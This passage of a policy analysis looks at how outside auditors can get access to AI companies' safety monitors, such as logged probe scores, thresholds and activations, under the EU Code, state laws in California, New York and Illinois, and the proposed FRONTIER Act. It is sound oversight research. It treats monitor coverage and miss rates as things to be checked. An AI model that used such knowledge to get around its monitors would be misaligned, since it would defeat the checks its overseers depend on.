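These evaluations explicitly cover safeguards. Evaluators should consider whether safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify releasing a model, the more deeply evaluators should test it. A company that releases a model because a probe will catch dangerous requests should expect a thorough test of that probe. The Code's list of what evaluators may need doesn't mention monitor scores or traffic logs, but it isn't exhaustive.

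A company can skip the outside evaluation if it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The second exemption works poorly for monitors because even if a new version is no more capable than the old one, it needs a new probe, which could be worse. The company must know of no difference in safeguards likely to increase the risk materially, but it might not know of such a difference if it hasn't tested the new probe.

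After release, the Code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, but it doesn't list activations. It forbids companies to retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, or to delay publication by more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional. A similar limit on delays would improve the contracts of embedded assessors.

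A company that gives evaluators too little access pays no fine under the Code itself. But it must describe the access it gave in a report to the AI Office, which can then use its powers under Article 92. The Commission must also take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for outside evaluations, takes a similar approach. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This at least ties access to the question being asked, so an auditor measuring a miss rate clearly needs flags, and one explaining the misses can make a case for activations. As with the Code, the two sides are left to argue over when each kind of access is necessary.

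### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but neither law gives those assessors any right of access.

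A company can accidentally create a right of access for outside testers. If its framework promises to show them monitor scores, withholding the scores would violate the framework, and the state could seek a penalty. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep its promises vague.

Without auditors, an employee may be the best source on a gap in coverage. California protects whistleblowers, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no such protections in New York's law.

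California has since begun to regulate auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a 2026 law, SB 813, starts a process for setting audit standards. Another law, AB 1405, creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. That ban could affect academics and campaign groups who test products through ordinary accounts, depending on how the state defines an audit. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

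### An Illinois auditor asks for monitor scores

Illinois is the first state to require an audit. From 1 January 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework and to hire an independent auditor each year. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It concerns only catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law is therefore relevant to a monitor for bioweapon requests, but probably not to one for ordinary fraud.

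Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights that the auditor must also have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that a monitor checks all customer traffic and flags at least 90% of requests for help with a mass-casualty attack. The auditor has to report whether the company complied, and asks for four things.

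The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That right probably covers **the threshold and the company's own test results**, because these are existing documents that bear directly on the promise.

The auditor needs **a month of logged scores and a separate count of traffic** to check the words "all customer traffic", so the case for access is again strong. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict notes and copying. Nobody can assess millions of scores by reading them, so the auditor should ask to run a counting program on the company's computers and take away the totals.

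The law is unclear on whether auditors can get scores for new test requests, because it grants access to materials and doesn't mention running experiments. The company could say that its own test results are sufficient. The auditor could answer that the law also requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, and that auditors normally test an important control themselves.

The auditor's weakest request is for activations from the layer the probe reads, because companies seldom store them and the auditor would be asking for new data. The request would be stronger if the auditor could show that the scores were unreliable without the activations.

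If the framework says only "We apply layered mitigations, which may include monitoring," the auditor has to establish that the company applies layered mitigations, and could do so without seeing any scores. Because the company writes the framework, it has considerable influence over what its auditor can demand. It can also weaken a promise later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

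The law sets no specific penalty for refusing to give an auditor a particular item, but it does penalise a company that fails to have an audit performed as the law requires. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials doesn't qualify, though no court has tested this argument. Only the attorney general can sue, so the auditor can't.

The auditor must describe in the report what information they reviewed, and can use that description to tell readers what was missing. The company publishes the report but may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. Even the copy that the attorney general can request may contain redactions.

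The audit tests whether the company substantially complied with the law and its own framework. It doesn't have to establish that the framework is any good, so a company that promised a poor monitor and ran it faithfully could pass.

### A federal bill with a broader test

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The verifiers would continuously assess whether a company's framework, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A poor monitor could fail that test even if the company had described it honestly. The bill's section on disclosure and incident reporting would also set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

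CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported the audit proposal in September, the first time it had endorsed such a federal mandate. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no progress since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

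A federal law could change the Illinois audit before it starts. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one national standard to replace the patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Illinois's law already allows a developer to comply through a federal law that the state has approved, if the federal law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

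### How bank examiners and accountants get access

US bank examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They keep their reports and most of what they learn confidential. Banks have shared sensitive records on these terms for generations, which weakens the claim that AI companies' secrets rule out deep access. But confidentiality also means that outsiders have to trust the regulator's judgement. The European Commission's power under Article 92 of the EU AI Act is the nearest equivalent for AI.

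Illinois's audit is more like a financial audit, in which the company chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditors can't seize records either, but they can refuse to approve the accounts, and a listed company needs that approval to satisfy regulators and investors. Executives who mislead an auditor break the law. Investors can sue auditors who approve false accounts, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts.

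The Illinois law creates little of this pressure. A company can keep selling a model even if the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion, and the law sets no penalty for a careless auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that would oversee AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States.

Financial audits also depend on records that companies make at the time of each transaction. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without such records. This applies strongly to monitors, because a right to see logged scores is useless if the company never logged them. The Illinois law doesn't require companies to log these scores.

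### Should a law name the level of access?

Vague wording favours the company, because the company knows what it has and decides first what is "appropriate" or "reasonably necessary". To challenge that decision, an auditor has to explain why they need something they haven't seen. A company that chooses its own auditor can also pick one that asks for less. A fixed minimum of access would remove that advantage and make audits of different companies easier to compare. It could also save the time companies and auditors now spend negotiating terms.

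But Goyal and colleagues warn that a level of access that suits one model may not suit another. The access auditors need also depends on the monitor. A right to see activations from one layer would not be enough to check Anthropic's probe and would be of little use for checking a text filter.

A list written into law could also become outdated quickly. A law that copied Bucknall and Trager's 2023 proposal for a research interface would have excluded activations shortly before providers began building monitors on them. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the defence think tank RUSI, describes its matrix of access types and risks as "living, evolving" for similar reasons.

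Asking for maximum access in every case would increase the security risks and may not be possible yet. Brundage and colleagues say that their two highest levels of assurance, which require the deepest access, are not yet feasible.

A rule about access to the model could also distract from other evidence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors primarily need access to people. Illinois's law guarantees access to materials but doesn't mention interviews.

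These are good objections to writing "white-box access" or "one layer of activations" into a law, but they are much weaker against a rule that specifies what auditors must be able to verify. A law could require a company to provide whatever an auditor needs to reproduce the error rates and coverage figures the company relies on, and to give written reasons for any refusal. The company might have to provide texts, scores and a threshold for a text filter, or run the auditor's program inside an enclave for a probe that reads every layer. The law would also have to require companies to publish the figures, or they could avoid the duty by publishing none.
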